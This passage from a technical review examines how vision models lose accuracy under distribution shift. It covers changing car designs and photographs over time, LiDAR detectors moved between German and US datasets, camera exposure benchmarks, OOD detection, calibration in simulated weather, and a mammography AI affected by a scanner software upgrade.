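Knowing the year and viewpoint gave almost as much accuracy as having unlabelled images of the test group. But the average mostly reflects changes in viewpoint, for example from the front of a car to its rear. The viewpoint changed between training and test in 720 of the 870 experiments, and only the year changed in the other 150. AdaGraph was also never tested on a year missing from its data, because other groups always showed cars of the test year from other angles, whereas a manufacturer preparing for the designs of 2030 has no such images.

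Mancini and colleagues also used the 2013 car collection, training on cars built before 1980 and testing on the rest in chronological order. An older method, which did not adapt, identified the correct maker out of three for 39.7% of the later cars. Random guessing would score 33% if the makers were equally common. A network with a normalisation layer scored 43.7%, and updating that layer after every 16 images, without any labels, raised the score to 47.3%. These scores confirm that the later cars were hard to recognise, but there is no matching score for unseen cars from before 1980, so we can't tell how much the change of period reduced accuracy.

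### Fourteen years of photographs

In a much larger study, *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data*, Pégeot, Feillet and colleagues (2025) sorted images by the date they were taken. Their dataset, VCT-107, contains 951,176 pictures that about 249,000 people uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr between 2007 and 2020. The pictures cover 107 classes, including lions, laptops and cars, and are divided into five two-year periods separated by one-year gaps.

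Pégeot and colleagues used networks that other researchers had trained on large image collections, without changing them. For each period, they trained only a final classifying layer on 200 images per class and tested it on 80 images per class from every period. The table gives the largest loss for any pair of training and test periods.

| Pretrained network | Largest loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
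|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet with 1,000 classes | 9.0 |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 7.2 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet with about 21,000 classes | 6.7 |
| CLIP, trained on images and their captions | 5.5 |

The typical loss was smaller, averaging 3.8 points for DINOv2 over all pairs of different periods, and it generally grew with the time between them. Accuracy fell when classifiers trained on recent photographs were tested on old ones, and vice versa. With only 20 training images per class, the average loss was 2.0 points, because the smaller training set lowered accuracy on the classifier's own period by 5.2 points and on other periods by only 3.3.

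Pretraining on varied images helped networks stay accurate across periods. A small network that Pégeot and colleagues trained from scratch on a single period lost the most accuracy on other periods. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, found a similar pattern in American yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013. The networks that were most accurate on the period they were trained on also lost accuracy fastest, because they relied on fine local details, which changed most over the decades. Pretrained networks used unchanged started with lower accuracy but declined more slowly.

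The eleven vehicle classes in VCT-107 are cars, trucks, buses, trams, motorcycles, tuk-tuks, aeroplanes, helicopters, sailboats, yachts and canoes. Pégeot and colleagues plot accuracy for vehicles as a group, but they don't state in the text how much it fell, and they give no figure for cars. They report that time affected human-made objects more than animals and plants.

That contrast is the study's best evidence about design. Between 2007 and 2020 people bought new cameras and changed how they took pictures, which affected photographs of lions as much as photographs of cars, but lions looked the same throughout. If the new cameras caused the whole loss, it should have been about equal for lions and cars. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people may have changed how they photograph their possessions more than how they photograph wildlife. Pégeot and colleagues list cameras, lighting,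 framing and the changing membership of Flickr as further causes of shift.

Some periods may also be harder than others for any classifier. CLIP can classify images by comparing them with the class names, without training on any period of VCT-107. Pégeot and colleagues report in their supplement that CLIP, used this way, scored between 85.3% and 87.4% on the first four periods and 84.0% on 2019–2020. Part of the drop on the newest photographs may therefore come from harder images, although CLIP's own training images may also have become dated.

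In *CaMiT*, Lin, Ambaw and colleagues (2025) collected 787,000 labelled Flickr photographs of 190 car models, taken between 2007 and 2023. For each model, they measured how far apart images from different years lie in CLIP's feature space. The features of the Citroën C3 shifted around 2016, when its third generation appeared, and those of the Volvo XC90 shifted around 2015, when its second generation appeared. The Citroën 2CV and the Porsche 356, whose designs did not change in these years, were among the most stable. Photographers used the same changing range of cameras for all of these cars, so the cameras alone can't explain why some cars' features shifted more than others'.

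*CaMiT* measured how accurately classifiers could name the car model in a photograph. Classifiers trained on one year's photographs did worse on photographs from earlier and later years. Retraining the whole network each year recovered some of the loss, but updating only the final layer worked better. Pégeot and colleagues found that such updates restored accuracy on photographs from past periods but did not improve it on photographs from periods after the update.

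### The same cars in different photographs

In *Fine-grained Recognition in the Wild*, Gebru, Hoffman and Li (2017) varied the source of the photographs but not the car designs. They used 71,030 images of 170 kinds of car, some from sales websites and some from Google Street View. They defined each kind by make, model, body type and a range of production years, such as the Chrysler PT Cruiser of 2006 to 2009, so both sources show the same designs.

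| Training images | Test images | Exact kind (170) | Make (17) | Body type (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Web | 73.9% | 85.0% | 92.0% |
| Web | Street | 8.5% | 36.2% | 59.7% |
| Street | Street | 18.9% | 51.9% | 73.9% |
| Web and street | Street | 27.9% | 56.4% | 75.8% |

Accuracy at naming the exact kind of car fell by 65 points although no design had changed. Sellers photograph cars up close and in full view. In Street View images, cars are small, blurred and often partly hidden, and the average car covers only a sixteenth as many pixels. The photographs in VCT-107 and *CaMiT* surely changed much less over the years, but the losses in VCT-107 are also only a few points. A modest change in how people photograph cars could account for a good part of them.

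Most of the 65 points did not come from the mismatch. In the third row of the table, even a network trained on street images classified only 18.9% of the street cars correctly, because those images are hard. Similarly, when an old network does badly on new images, its training data may be out of date, or the new images may be harder for every network.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, propose a measure that separates the two, the temporal adaptation score:

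score = average accuracy of the old network on later periods / average accuracy of networks trained on those periods

A score near 100% means that retraining would gain little. In one example, a network classified yearbook portraits from around 1970 with 99% accuracy and later ones with only 77%, yet its score was about 90%. Networks trained on the later portraits must therefore have averaged about 77/0.9 = 86%. So roughly 13 of the 22 lost points come from the later portraits being harder to classify, and the other 9 from outdated training.

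The same division works for the web and street images. The web network reaches 8.5/18.9 = 45% of the street network's accuracy on the exact kind of car, and 59.7/73.9 = 81% on body type. These ratios depend on the quality of the reference network, since a poorly trained one would make an outdated network look current. Training on both sources raised accuracy on the exact kind to 27.9%, and the web network reaches only 30% of that.

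Iovine and colleagues also define a stability horizon, the number of years for which a network keeps at least a chosen share of the reference accuracy. On satellite images, with the share set at 60%, the horizon averaged 5.1 years for a network that they updated with each year's data and then left unchanged. They did not test cars, but *CaMiT* has separate training and test photographs for each year, so researchers could calculate both measures from it. Manufacturers cannot use either measure to predict a loss of accuracy, because both require labelled images from the later period.

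### Trained in Germany, tested in the United States

Designs also differ between countries. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared five driving datasets. KITTI comes from the German city of Karlsruhe and its surroundings. Argoverse, Lyft and Waymo come from the United States, and nuScenes comes from Boston and Singapore. Wang and colleagues trained detectors to draw three-dimensional boxes around cars from LiDAR data, then tested each detector on every dataset.

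A predicted box counted as correct only if its IoU with the true box was above 0.7. The detector trained on KITTI scored 12.6 on Waymo, compared with 67.7 for one trained on Waymo itself. (The scores are average precision, the version of mAP for a single class.)

Wang and colleagues tested detectors on KITTI and found that those trained on other datasets located most of the cars but drew the boxes badly. When the required IoU was lowered to 0.4 or less, these detectors did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. Their boxes tended to match the size of the cars in their training data. An average car measures 3.89 by 1.62 metres in KITTI and 4.80 by 2.11 metres in Waymo.

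A single vehicle shows how much size matters to the score. Suppose a pickup truck 5.3 metres long and 2.0 metres wide stands in front of a detector trained on small German cars. The detector finds it and draws a box of 3.9 by 1.6 metres that lies entirely inside the true outline. The overlap is then the whole predicted box:

IoU = (3.9 × 1.6) / (5.3 × 2.0) = 6.24 / 10.6 = 0.59

The box fails the test, so the truck counts as missed and the box as a false alarm. If the predicted box is also only 1.53 metres high and the truck is 1.9 metres high, the three-dimensional IoU drops to 0.47. The same can happen with ordinary cars. A box of KITTI's average car size, centred perfectly on a car of Waymo's average size, has an IoU of 0.62 seen from above and 0.53 in three dimensions.

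How much such an error matters depends on the manoeuvre. A sensor sees only the near sides of a vehicle, so the detector has to estimate where the far end is, based on the vehicles in its training data. For a car following the truck, the position of the truck's rear matters most, and the detector may place it correctly. For a car that overtakes and pulls back in, the position of the truck's front matters, and the predicted box ends 1.4 metres short of it.

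Wang and colleagues corrected for size without labelled data from the new country. They calculated the differences in average length, width and height between the two collections and added them to the dimensions of every car's box in the training data. They stretched or shrank the laser points inside each box to match, then trained the detector further on the altered scenes. The table shows the results for cars up to 70 metres away, excluding the most heavily hidden ones. The last column compares the uncorrected detector with one trained on the test collection and gives the share of the gap between them that the correction closed.

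| Trained on | Tested on | Uncorrected | Size-corrected | Trained on the test collection | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Argoverse | 22.2 | 37.1 | 42.8 | 72% |
| KITTI | nuScenes | 8.8 | 15.8 | 20.5 | 60% |
| KITTI | Lyft | 34.2 | 53.5 | 65.5 | 62% |
| KITTI | Waymo | 12.6 | 49.4 | 67.7 | 67% |
| Argoverse | KITTI | 33.3 | 41.9 | 66.7 | 26% |
| nuScenes | KITTI | 10.1 | 30.8 | 66.7 | 37% |
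| Lyft | KITTI | 33.9 | 58.9 | 66.7 | 76% |
| Waymo | KITTI | 12.6 | 49.7 | 66.7 | 69% |

Differences in car size explain most of the gap for detectors trained in Germany, as Wang and colleagues conclude, but much less of it for two of the four detectors tested in Germany. The correction helped less, and sometimes made results worse, between datasets from the United States, where car sizes are similar, as expected if it works by adjusting for size.

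Adding the size difference to the finished boxes without further training worked poorly. For detectors trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo, the score rose only from 12.6 to 13.9, and in the other direction it fell from 12.6 to 4.1. The detectors' boxes had already shifted slightly towards the size of the new cars, so adding the full difference overshot. Using a few labels from the new country worked about as well as the size correction with further training. Further training on ten labelled scenes raised the KITTI-to-Waymo score to 54.4.

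Some of the difference in size may come from the labels rather than the cars. Wang and colleagues also looked up the dimensions of cars sold over four recent years. Cars sold in the United States were on average 0.75 metres longer than cars sold in Germany, close to the 0.78-metre difference in box length between KITTI and the other collections. But they were only 0.14 metres wider, while the boxes differ in width by 0.37 metres. KITTI's boxes are narrower than the average car sold in Germany (1.79 metres), and Waymo's are wider than the average car sold in the United States (1.93 metres). KITTI dates from 2011, when cars may have been narrower, but annotators may also have followed different rules, for example about whether to include wing mirrors. The collections also define "car" differently. Waymo puts all vehicles in that class, and Ford's F-Series pickups are labelled as cars in Argoverse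 but sometimes as trucks in nuScenes.

The sensors differ as well. According to *GBlobs* (2025), a study of LiDAR detectors across collections, a single scan has about 118,000 points in KITTI, 160,000 in Waymo and 25,000 in nuScenes, and detectors become biased towards the point pattern of their training data. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they moved one type of detector from Waymo to other collections and found that evening out the number of points improved the results. *MAGneT-3D* (2026), which tests camera-based detectors on four collections, reports that cars also appear at markedly different positions around the recording vehicle. Size correction leaves all these differences in place, and they may explain much of the remaining gap.

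### Naming a model and detecting a vehicle

Most of these studies test classifiers that name a car's model, maker or body type. A driving system mainly has to detect vehicles and determine how large they are and where they are going. A new design affects these tasks differently because a model classifier has to learn the details that distinguish a new Citroën C3 from the old one, while a detector can rely on what the two cars share. For example, Tesla's software has detected the company's own Cybertruck but misidentified it, showing it as a sedan on the display.

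The results so far fit this distinction. The web network did better on body types than on exact kinds of car, and the German detectors found American cars but got their size wrong.

*CaMiT* offers indirect evidence on detection. Lin and colleagues found the cars in their photographs with a detector trained on COCO, an image collection published in 2014. The detector marked 13.2 million cars in photographs taken up to 2023, so it evidently recognised many designs newer than its training images. But the study can't show how many cars the detector missed, because those cars never entered the dataset. Lin and colleagues also discarded cars that the detector scored below 0.6, and unfamiliar designs would be likely to score in that range.

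Later filtering steps made unusual cars even rarer. Lin and colleagues kept a label only when four separate machine-learning models agreed on the car's name. They also required at least 31 labelled photographs of a car model in each of at least five years, which in effect excludes anything launched after 2019. *CaMiT* therefore measures how familiar car models change, but provides little evidence about the first months of a radically new one.

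Developers can teach a system to name a new car model without collecting photographs of it or retraining a network. *Zero-Shot Vehicle Model Recognition via Text-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system that turns an image of a car into a written description and looks up the closest entries in a database of described models. A language model then picks the most likely name. When a manufacturer releases a car, someone adds a description of it to the database. The method still depends on the system describing an unfamiliar shape correctly, and on another program finding the car first.

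None of these studies measures how often a detector misses newly released vehicles. Researchers could test this with recent footage from one fleet, without needing two collections from different years or countries. They would label every vehicle with its model and compare miss rates for designs launched before and after the detector's training images were collected. Old and new designs would then share the same camera, streets and weather. The researchers would still have to match the vehicles for size, distance and how much of each was hidden, since a small or low new model would be harder to detect whatever its front looked like.

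## Experiments comparing mild shifts with extreme inputs

Most experiments so far compare images taken before and after a change. Others increase a shift in steps, from mild to extreme. At each step, researchers can measure a network's error rate, whether its confidence falls along with its accuracy, and whether an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags the shift, though few studies measure all three.

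### One picture, 64 photographs

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built the ImageNet-ES dataset by photographing 2,000 pictures from 200 ImageNet classes, displayed on a screen in a dark room. They varied the room lights and the camera's shutter speed, aperture and ISO (its sensitivity to light). For each of the 1,000 test pictures, they took 54 shots with manual settings and ten with automatic exposure.

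The manual settings in ImageNet-ES vary the ISO by a factor of 64, the shutter time by a factor of 250 and the light through the aperture by a factor of about 10. The brightest setting would therefore give roughly 160,000 times the signal of the darkest if pixel values had no upper limit. Even the smallest single step, one position of the aperture, changes the signal threefold. The dataset therefore ranges from moderate changes to frames in which the object is barely visible, and it offers little evidence about changes as small as a workshop recalibration.

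| Network | Original pictures | Best manual setting | Average over manual settings | Automatic exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 80.1% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 83.8% | 58.1% | 51.4% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 94.7% | 77.6% | 79.1% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 94.2% | 79.6% | 84.3% |

The averages combine very different results. With the lights on, ResNet-50 named 79% of the objects correctly in its five best settings and 4.5% in its five worst. OpenCLIP-h lost no accuracy at its best setting, even though every image had been displayed on a screen and captured again through a lens and another sensor.

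The networks scored best with some settings that made photographs so pale that a person would struggle to make out the object, and worst with some that left the object easy to see. Looking at a few images is therefore a poor way to check whether a camera change is harmless.

Results on the dataset also support the earlier objection to corruptions that no camera produces. Training ResNet-50 with two strong digital augmentations raised its accuracy on digitally corrupted images from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. Adding real photographs from the same studio to the basic training raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8%.

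### Why mild shifts pass an OOD detector

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how much each image differs from the training data and flags images that score above a threshold. The oldest common method, maximum softmax probability, treats the classifier's low confidence as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. Newer methods use the network's internal features. For example, KNN measures the distance from an image's features to those of the nearest training images, and ViM measures how far the image's features lie from the directions in which training features vary most.

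Suppose that scores for ordinary images follow a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the developers accept false alarms on 5% of them. The limit is then 1.64. If extreme inputs average 5 with the same spread, the detector flags practically all of them. A mild shift that adds 0.5 to every score raises the share of flagged images only from 5% to 13%. Lowering the limit to 0.5 would catch half of the shifted images, but it would also flag 31% of the ordinary ones. No limit works well because the two sets of scores overlap. (A detector that watches a long stream of images can notice that the average has moved.)

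The scores in ImageNet-ES overlap even more. Baek and colleagues first confirmed that three detectors, including ViM, could separate ordinary photographs of known objects from pictures of textures, which belong to no class the network had learned. But the scores for rephotographed pictures of known objects covered the whole range, from those typical of the ordinary photographs to those typical of the textures. A detector can therefore rate an underexposed photograph of a car as less familiar than a picture of a texture.

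The researchers then tested whether the scores at least picked out the images that the network got wrong. Across the 54 manual settings, maximum softmax probability and a refinement of it called ODIN rated images as more familiar where accuracy was higher, but the link was weaker for three newer methods. As accuracy approached zero, ViM rated images as *more* familiar, so it accepted many that the network had misclassified. One possible reason is the shrinking signal that Kang and colleagues described, since a nearly empty frame activates few learned patterns and so has little to mark it as unfamiliar.

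ViM did better than the other methods at detecting unknown objects, the task its developers designed it for. A good score on the usual OOD benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will flag images from a badly exposed camera.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, tested shifts that affect everything in view, as a camera fault would. They applied 15 digital corruptions, at the highest standard strength, to pictures of both known and unknown objects. Detectors that rely on stored statistics of the training data dropped to an AUC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance. Known and unknown objects were still separable in the features, but along a direction that changed with the corruption, which fixed statistics cannot track.

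### Photographs of prints

A screen gives off its own light, so room lighting affects a photograph of it less than a photograph of a solid object. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, therefore repeated the experiment with printed pictures. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, contains 192,000 photographs of 1,000 prints under six lighting arrangements.

The same paper introduced Lens, a method that photographs a scene with several camera settings and keeps the shot on which the network is most confident. Lens uses confidence because it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the scores of four OOD methods did, in a comparison of three networks on ImageNet-ES. The OOD scores overlapped heavily between right and wrong answers. On the two datasets, Lens raised accuracy by up to 47.6 percentage points over other approaches.

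Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, asked how much of this came from the camera settings and how much from the way the prints were made and photographed. They reprinted 20 of the 1,000 pictures in two sizes and photographed each size with the camera zoomed out and zoomed in. The table gives average accuracy over 12 network configurations for the same 20 pictures.

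| Source of photographs | Automatic exposure | Lens | Average over manual settings | Best setting for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES-Diverse as released | 28.4% | 49.0% | 19.8% | 74.6% |
| Small print, zoomed out | 53.9% | 52.3% | 31.2% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 37.4% | 81.3% |
| Large print, zoomed out | 86.3% | 85.1% | 56.4% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 58.9% | 95.8% |

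With the camera zoomed out, enlarging the print raised accuracy under automatic exposure by 32 points, although the lights and camera settings stayed the same. In the released dataset, a picture that was originally 500 pixels wide typically fills only about 280 pixels of the photograph, so the networks lose fine detail whatever the exposure. Yuan and colleagues also suspect that the camera's light meter may average over the large white page and choose an exposure that leaves the small picture in the middle too dark. They could not confirm this because the uncropped photographs are not public.

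The low accuracy on ImageNet-ES-Diverse therefore reflects more than the harm from light and sensor settings. Lens also beats automatic exposure by more than 20 points on the released photographs but has no advantage in any of the four new sets. This shows that an advantage that large depends on the set-up, though twenty pictures are too few to show that automatic exposure is better.

Other findings still hold. Camera settings matter a great deal. Even with large prints, the average manual setting scored about 30 points below automatic exposure. Large pretrained networks also perform better. Under automatic exposure, DINOv2-g beat ResNet-50 by 24 to 69 points in the four new sets. Confidence helps predict whether an answer is right. With large prints and the camera zoomed out, an average manual shot gave the right answer 56% of the time, compared with 85% for the most confident shot.

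A small test with real objects is harder to interpret. It used four objects (a dog, two cars and a frog, some or all of them scale models) under three lighting conditions. Automatic exposure scored 62.5% and Lens 51.4%, while choosing the best setting for each image gave 97.9%. The last figure is inflated because an image counts as a success if any of 288 settings gives a right answer, and any of 118 dog breeds is accepted for the dog.

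Yuan and colleagues tested neither OOD detectors nor the older screen photographs that produced the overlapping scores, so their critique does not overturn those results. Lee and colleagues' results with digital corruptions, which involve no rephotographing, support the same conclusion. It is suspicious, however, that eight of the eleven network versions did worse on the screen photographs with automatic exposure than with the average manual setting, even though some manual settings are nearly useless. A camera metering a bright screen in a dark room can easily overexpose it, so the automatic-exposure results may be due more to the studio setup than to how cameras perform on the road.

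### Right answers with too little confidence

A shift can push the confidence of a correct answer below the operating threshold. The system then ignores an object that the network recognised, although accuracy has not changed.

In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this kind of case to argue for comparing results image by image. They ran 44 classifiers on the screen and print photographs and called a camera setting mild if the classifiers' average accuracy was at least 40%, severe if it was between 20% and 40%, and extreme if it was below 20%. The mild category includes far greater accuracy losses than a recalibration would normally cause.

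They also tested whether developers can predict which images will fail. From the pictures each classifier had named correctly in the original, they picked out the borderline cases, the fifth on which it was least confident. Under the mild settings, this fifth contained 58% of the later failures on screen photographs and 36% of those on prints, compared with about 20% expected from a random fifth. Ranking the pictures by how well they survived digital corruptions did better, identifying 67% of the screen failures and 45% of the print failures.

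### Weather that worsens by degrees

*SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022), a dataset from the CARLA simulator, reproduces the continuous changes in driving conditions. It contains more than 4,800 simulated drives with varying cloud, rain, fog, daylight and traffic. The researchers trained networks only on clear days and tested them in other conditions. They report results from both the simulator and BDD100K, a collection of real driving footage.

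| Condition | Detection, mAP | Segmentation, mean IoU | Calibration error, simulated | Calibration error, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 46.9 | 83.6 | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| Partly cloudy | 47.4 | 79.3 | 32.6 | 23.2 |
| Overcast | 41.1 | 79.4 | 14.2 | 9.9 |
| Rain | 41.3 | 54.6 | 64.3 | 7.7 |
| Dawn or dusk | 37.3 | 60.8 | 43.7 | 10.6 |
| Fog | 21.0 | 62.4 | 48.8 | 9.7 |
| Night | 15.4 | 42.8 | 64.7 | 48.6 |

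A partly cloudy sky did not lower the object detector's score, but it lowered the segmentation network's by 4.3 points, so a shift that is harmless for one task can harm another. The most harmful weather also differed between the networks. Fog lowered the detector's score by 55% and rain by only 12%, while the segmentation network's score fell by 25% in fog and 35% in rain. No single scale from mild to extreme can therefore rank these conditions by severity for both networks.

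Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between a network's confidence and how often it is right. The figures here are for segmentation. In the simulator, a partly cloudy sky raised calibration error tenfold while accuracy fell only slightly, so confidence became unreliable before accuracy did. The largest simulated errors seem inconsistent with the accuracy figures. A network that is overconfident by 64 points can be right about at most 36% of pixels, but a network with a mean IoU of 54.6 in rain would normally be right about many more. The calibration test may have used a weaker network or a different measure of confidence.

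Sun and colleagues conclude that calibration also worsens away from the training conditions in real footage. Their figures support this for cloud and especially for night. In real rain, fog, overcast weather and twilight, calibration error stayed within about 2 points of its clear-day value. Averaging several networks cut the error in unfamiliar conditions from 45.2 to 18.0 in simulation, but only from 18.4 to 17.5 in real footage. This difference is a reason to distrust the size of the simulated effects, though detection and segmentation scores followed similar trends in both settings.

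Gradual change can also help a network adapt. Training on unlabelled images of steadily darker scenes raised the segmentation score at night from 42.8 to 47.3, compared with 45.3 when training went straight from day to night. In fog, both approaches made the network worse. Networks that updated themselves on every frame improved as conditions changed but did not regain their original accuracy when clear daylight returned.

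### A proposed limit for safe use

If error grows with a shift, there may be a point at which the system should stop and hand over to a person. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, tried to find that point using a driving game and networks that compute a steering angle from each image. They added the same number to every pixel value, from −120 to +120 on the scale of 0 to 255, and compared over 10 million predicted angles with the game's own steering.

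They judged from plots of the angles that the networks steered acceptably with shifts of up to 40 in either direction and were at the limit by 80. To turn this into a rule, they measured how much the pixel-value histograms of two images overlap, where 1 is a perfect match. They proposed accepting the network's steering only if a new image's histogram overlaps by more than 0.40 with that of a randomly chosen training image. They argue that a loss of accuracy must be expected below such a threshold.

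The rule doesn't fit the paper's own measurements well. The paper gives the overlaps for 20 pairs of images, each with a darkening and a brightening of 40. Of these 40 supposedly safe cases, 14 have overlaps below 0.40. The rule does reject every shift of 80. It fits poorly because two frames from the same road differ in brightness even before any shift, so the overlap depends on which training image the system happens to draw.

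A histogram also ignores where the pixels are. If a fault mirrored the image left to right, the overlap with the original would still be 1, even though the car should steer the opposite way from what the image suggests. Conversely, a network trained on images of varied brightness might steer well at an overlap the rule forbids.

The threshold is therefore specific to this game, these networks and one kind of shift. A weaker form of the study's general claim holds, since a brightness change large enough to clip every pixel value will make any network fail. But nothing in the results suggests a natural boundary before that point. The limit depends on how much error the operator will tolerate. The test also understates the consequences of errors, because the networks predicted steering angles for saved frames, while in real driving a steering error changes what the camera records next.

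### Predicting accuracy after a shift

A developer choosing between two networks would like to know whether the one that does better on old images will also do better on new ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained and tested more than 3,000 models and found that it usually does. When they plotted accuracy after a shift against accuracy before it, the models fell close to a line:

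Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. With a = 0.7 and b = 0, a model that scores 95% before the shift scores 87.5% after it, and a model that scores 99% scores 94.8%. The better model stays ahead, but it makes about five times as many errors as before, compared with two and a half times as many for the weaker model.

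The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, 98.4% on satellite images from later years, and 94% on artificially brightened photographs. Models of very different kinds, and models trained for longer or on more data, followed the same lines.

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model in which each class forms a round cloud of points in a high-dimensional space, and a shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ. The slope of the line is then α/γ for every classifier that divides the space with a flat boundary. This still holds if the shift also moves the clouds in a random direction, because in a high-dimensional space a random direction is almost at right angles to anything a classifier relies on. A recalibration that alters exactly the colours a network relies on would break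 the assumption that the direction is random.

The known exceptions include the kinds of change that new sensors can cause. The Camelyon17 dataset contains microscope images of breast tissue from several hospitals, which stain and photograph their samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy at the old hospitals, accuracy at a new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Added noise was another exception. The line relating accuracy on the original and noisy images accounted for only 44% of the variation when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, but for 93% when neighbouring pixels varied together as they do in photographs. New equipment with different colours and noise may therefore change the ranking of models even if a change in brightness does not.

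Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that the line can even slope downwards. On Camelyon17, further training of a network's last layer often raised accuracy at the old hospitals while lowering it at the new one. They saw similar trade-offs, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets. Earlier studies could miss this because they mostly compared models trained until they did well on old images, which leaves out models that are less accurate on those images but more accurate on new ones. In the car example, a network that learns to rely on grilles would become more accurate on old designs and less accurate on new ones.

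One informal suggestion is that the relation between a network's accuracy on the original data and its accuracy on shifted data depends on the size of the shift. On this account, the more accurate networks stay ahead after a very small shift. After a larger one, some features that used to help become misleading, and the networks' ranking can change or reverse. After an extreme one, every network does badly. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) add in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can also make the relation negative.

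*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) shows that when networks' accuracy on shifted images is linearly related to their accuracy on the original distribution, the rate at which pairs of networks agree with each other follows a similar line. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so developers can use it to estimate accuracy on new, unlabelled images. They still need some way of knowing whether this relationship holds for their shift.

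### What a detector should flag

Researchers disagree about what an OOD detector should flag. Some want it to flag any image that differs from the training data, including a familiar car in new colours. Others want it to flag only images the network gets wrong, a definition that Baek and colleagues adopt from Averly and Chao. A third group wants it to flag only unknown objects and to treat shifted images of known objects as known. Benchmarks based on this principle are called full-spectrum. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) refines them by giving known and unknown objects similar shifts, so that a detector cannot score well just by recognising image style.

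Flagging every shift can raise the alarm before errors occur, and it requires no judgement about which errors matter. The drawback is that many of the alarms may be unnecessary. On ImageNet-ES, a perfect detector of this kind would flag every photograph taken at OpenCLIP-h's best camera setting, although the model gets about 95% of them right. A driver would soon ignore a system that raised so many unnecessary alarms. With ResNet-50 at its worst settings, the driver would need the alarms, because the model gets more than 95% of the photographs wrong.

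*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that unfamiliarity is a usable proxy for error. It compared the accuracy of 50 versions of a network that classifies radar images with the share of images that a nearest-neighbour detector labelled familiar. The correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.36 and were statistically significant for only one of three image sets.

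Flagging only errors avoids needless alarms, but whether an image should be flagged then depends on the network. The same photograph may need a flag with ResNet-50 but not with DINOv2-g, and a software update can change which images need one. The task is also as hard as knowing when the network is wrong, and confidence, the best of the simple scores in these tests, misses mistakes the network makes with high confidence. Methods that improve OOD scores do not correct the network's mistakes. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that several of them left average accuracy on corrupted images roughly unchanged.

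Much of the disagreement comes from using one alarm for two purposes. One is to check whether the current output is reliable enough for braking decisions, and a harmless tint is irrelevant to that. The other is to inform the engineers who maintain the fleet, who want to know about the tint even if every output is still correct, because the next change may add to it.

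## Records from systems in use

The best measurement of a sensor change in a deployed system comes from breast screening in north-east Scotland. Women there aged about 50 to 70 have routine mammograms (breast X-rays), with two views of each breast. Two specialists read each set of images, and a third decides if they disagree. The service recalls women with suspicious images for further tests, and the recall rate is the share of screened women it recalls.

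Researchers in Aberdeen tested a commercial AI program, Mia, on stored mammograms of 55,916 women screened between April 2016 and March 2019. The test did not affect anyone's care. Mia gives each woman's images a score between 0 and 1, and its supplier, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had set the operating threshold at 0.1117.

At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with 5.0% for the human service. Mia still ranked the images well, with an AUC of 0.95 for the cancers that screening had found, so the main problem was the threshold. All five X-ray machines were the same model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia, but nobody had evaluated Mia on the Dimensions.

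### A software upgrade in Scotland

Kheiron used a sample of the Scottish data to set a new threshold of 0.2938. At this threshold, the monthly recall rate jumped on a different date for each of four machines. The image file headers record which software produced the images, and each jump coincided with that machine's upgrade from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, did not get the upgrade during the study.

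| | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader, monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First human reader, share of cancers caught | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First human reader, share of healthy women cleared | 95.1% | 95.6% |

This is strong evidence that the upgrade caused the jump. Mia did not change during the study. A change in the region's population would not have coincided with the upgrade of each machine, and the human readers, who assessed the same women, did not start recalling more of them. The upgrade made several changes that could affect the images, but the researchers did not identify which one was responsible.

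The upgrade explains only part of the original 47.7% recall rate, because just 10,256 of the screens came after it. Even if Mia had recalled every woman screened after the upgrade at the supplier's threshold, it must also have recalled at least 36% of those screened before. Most of the excess therefore came from an earlier mismatch between Mia's threshold and this scanner model or site.

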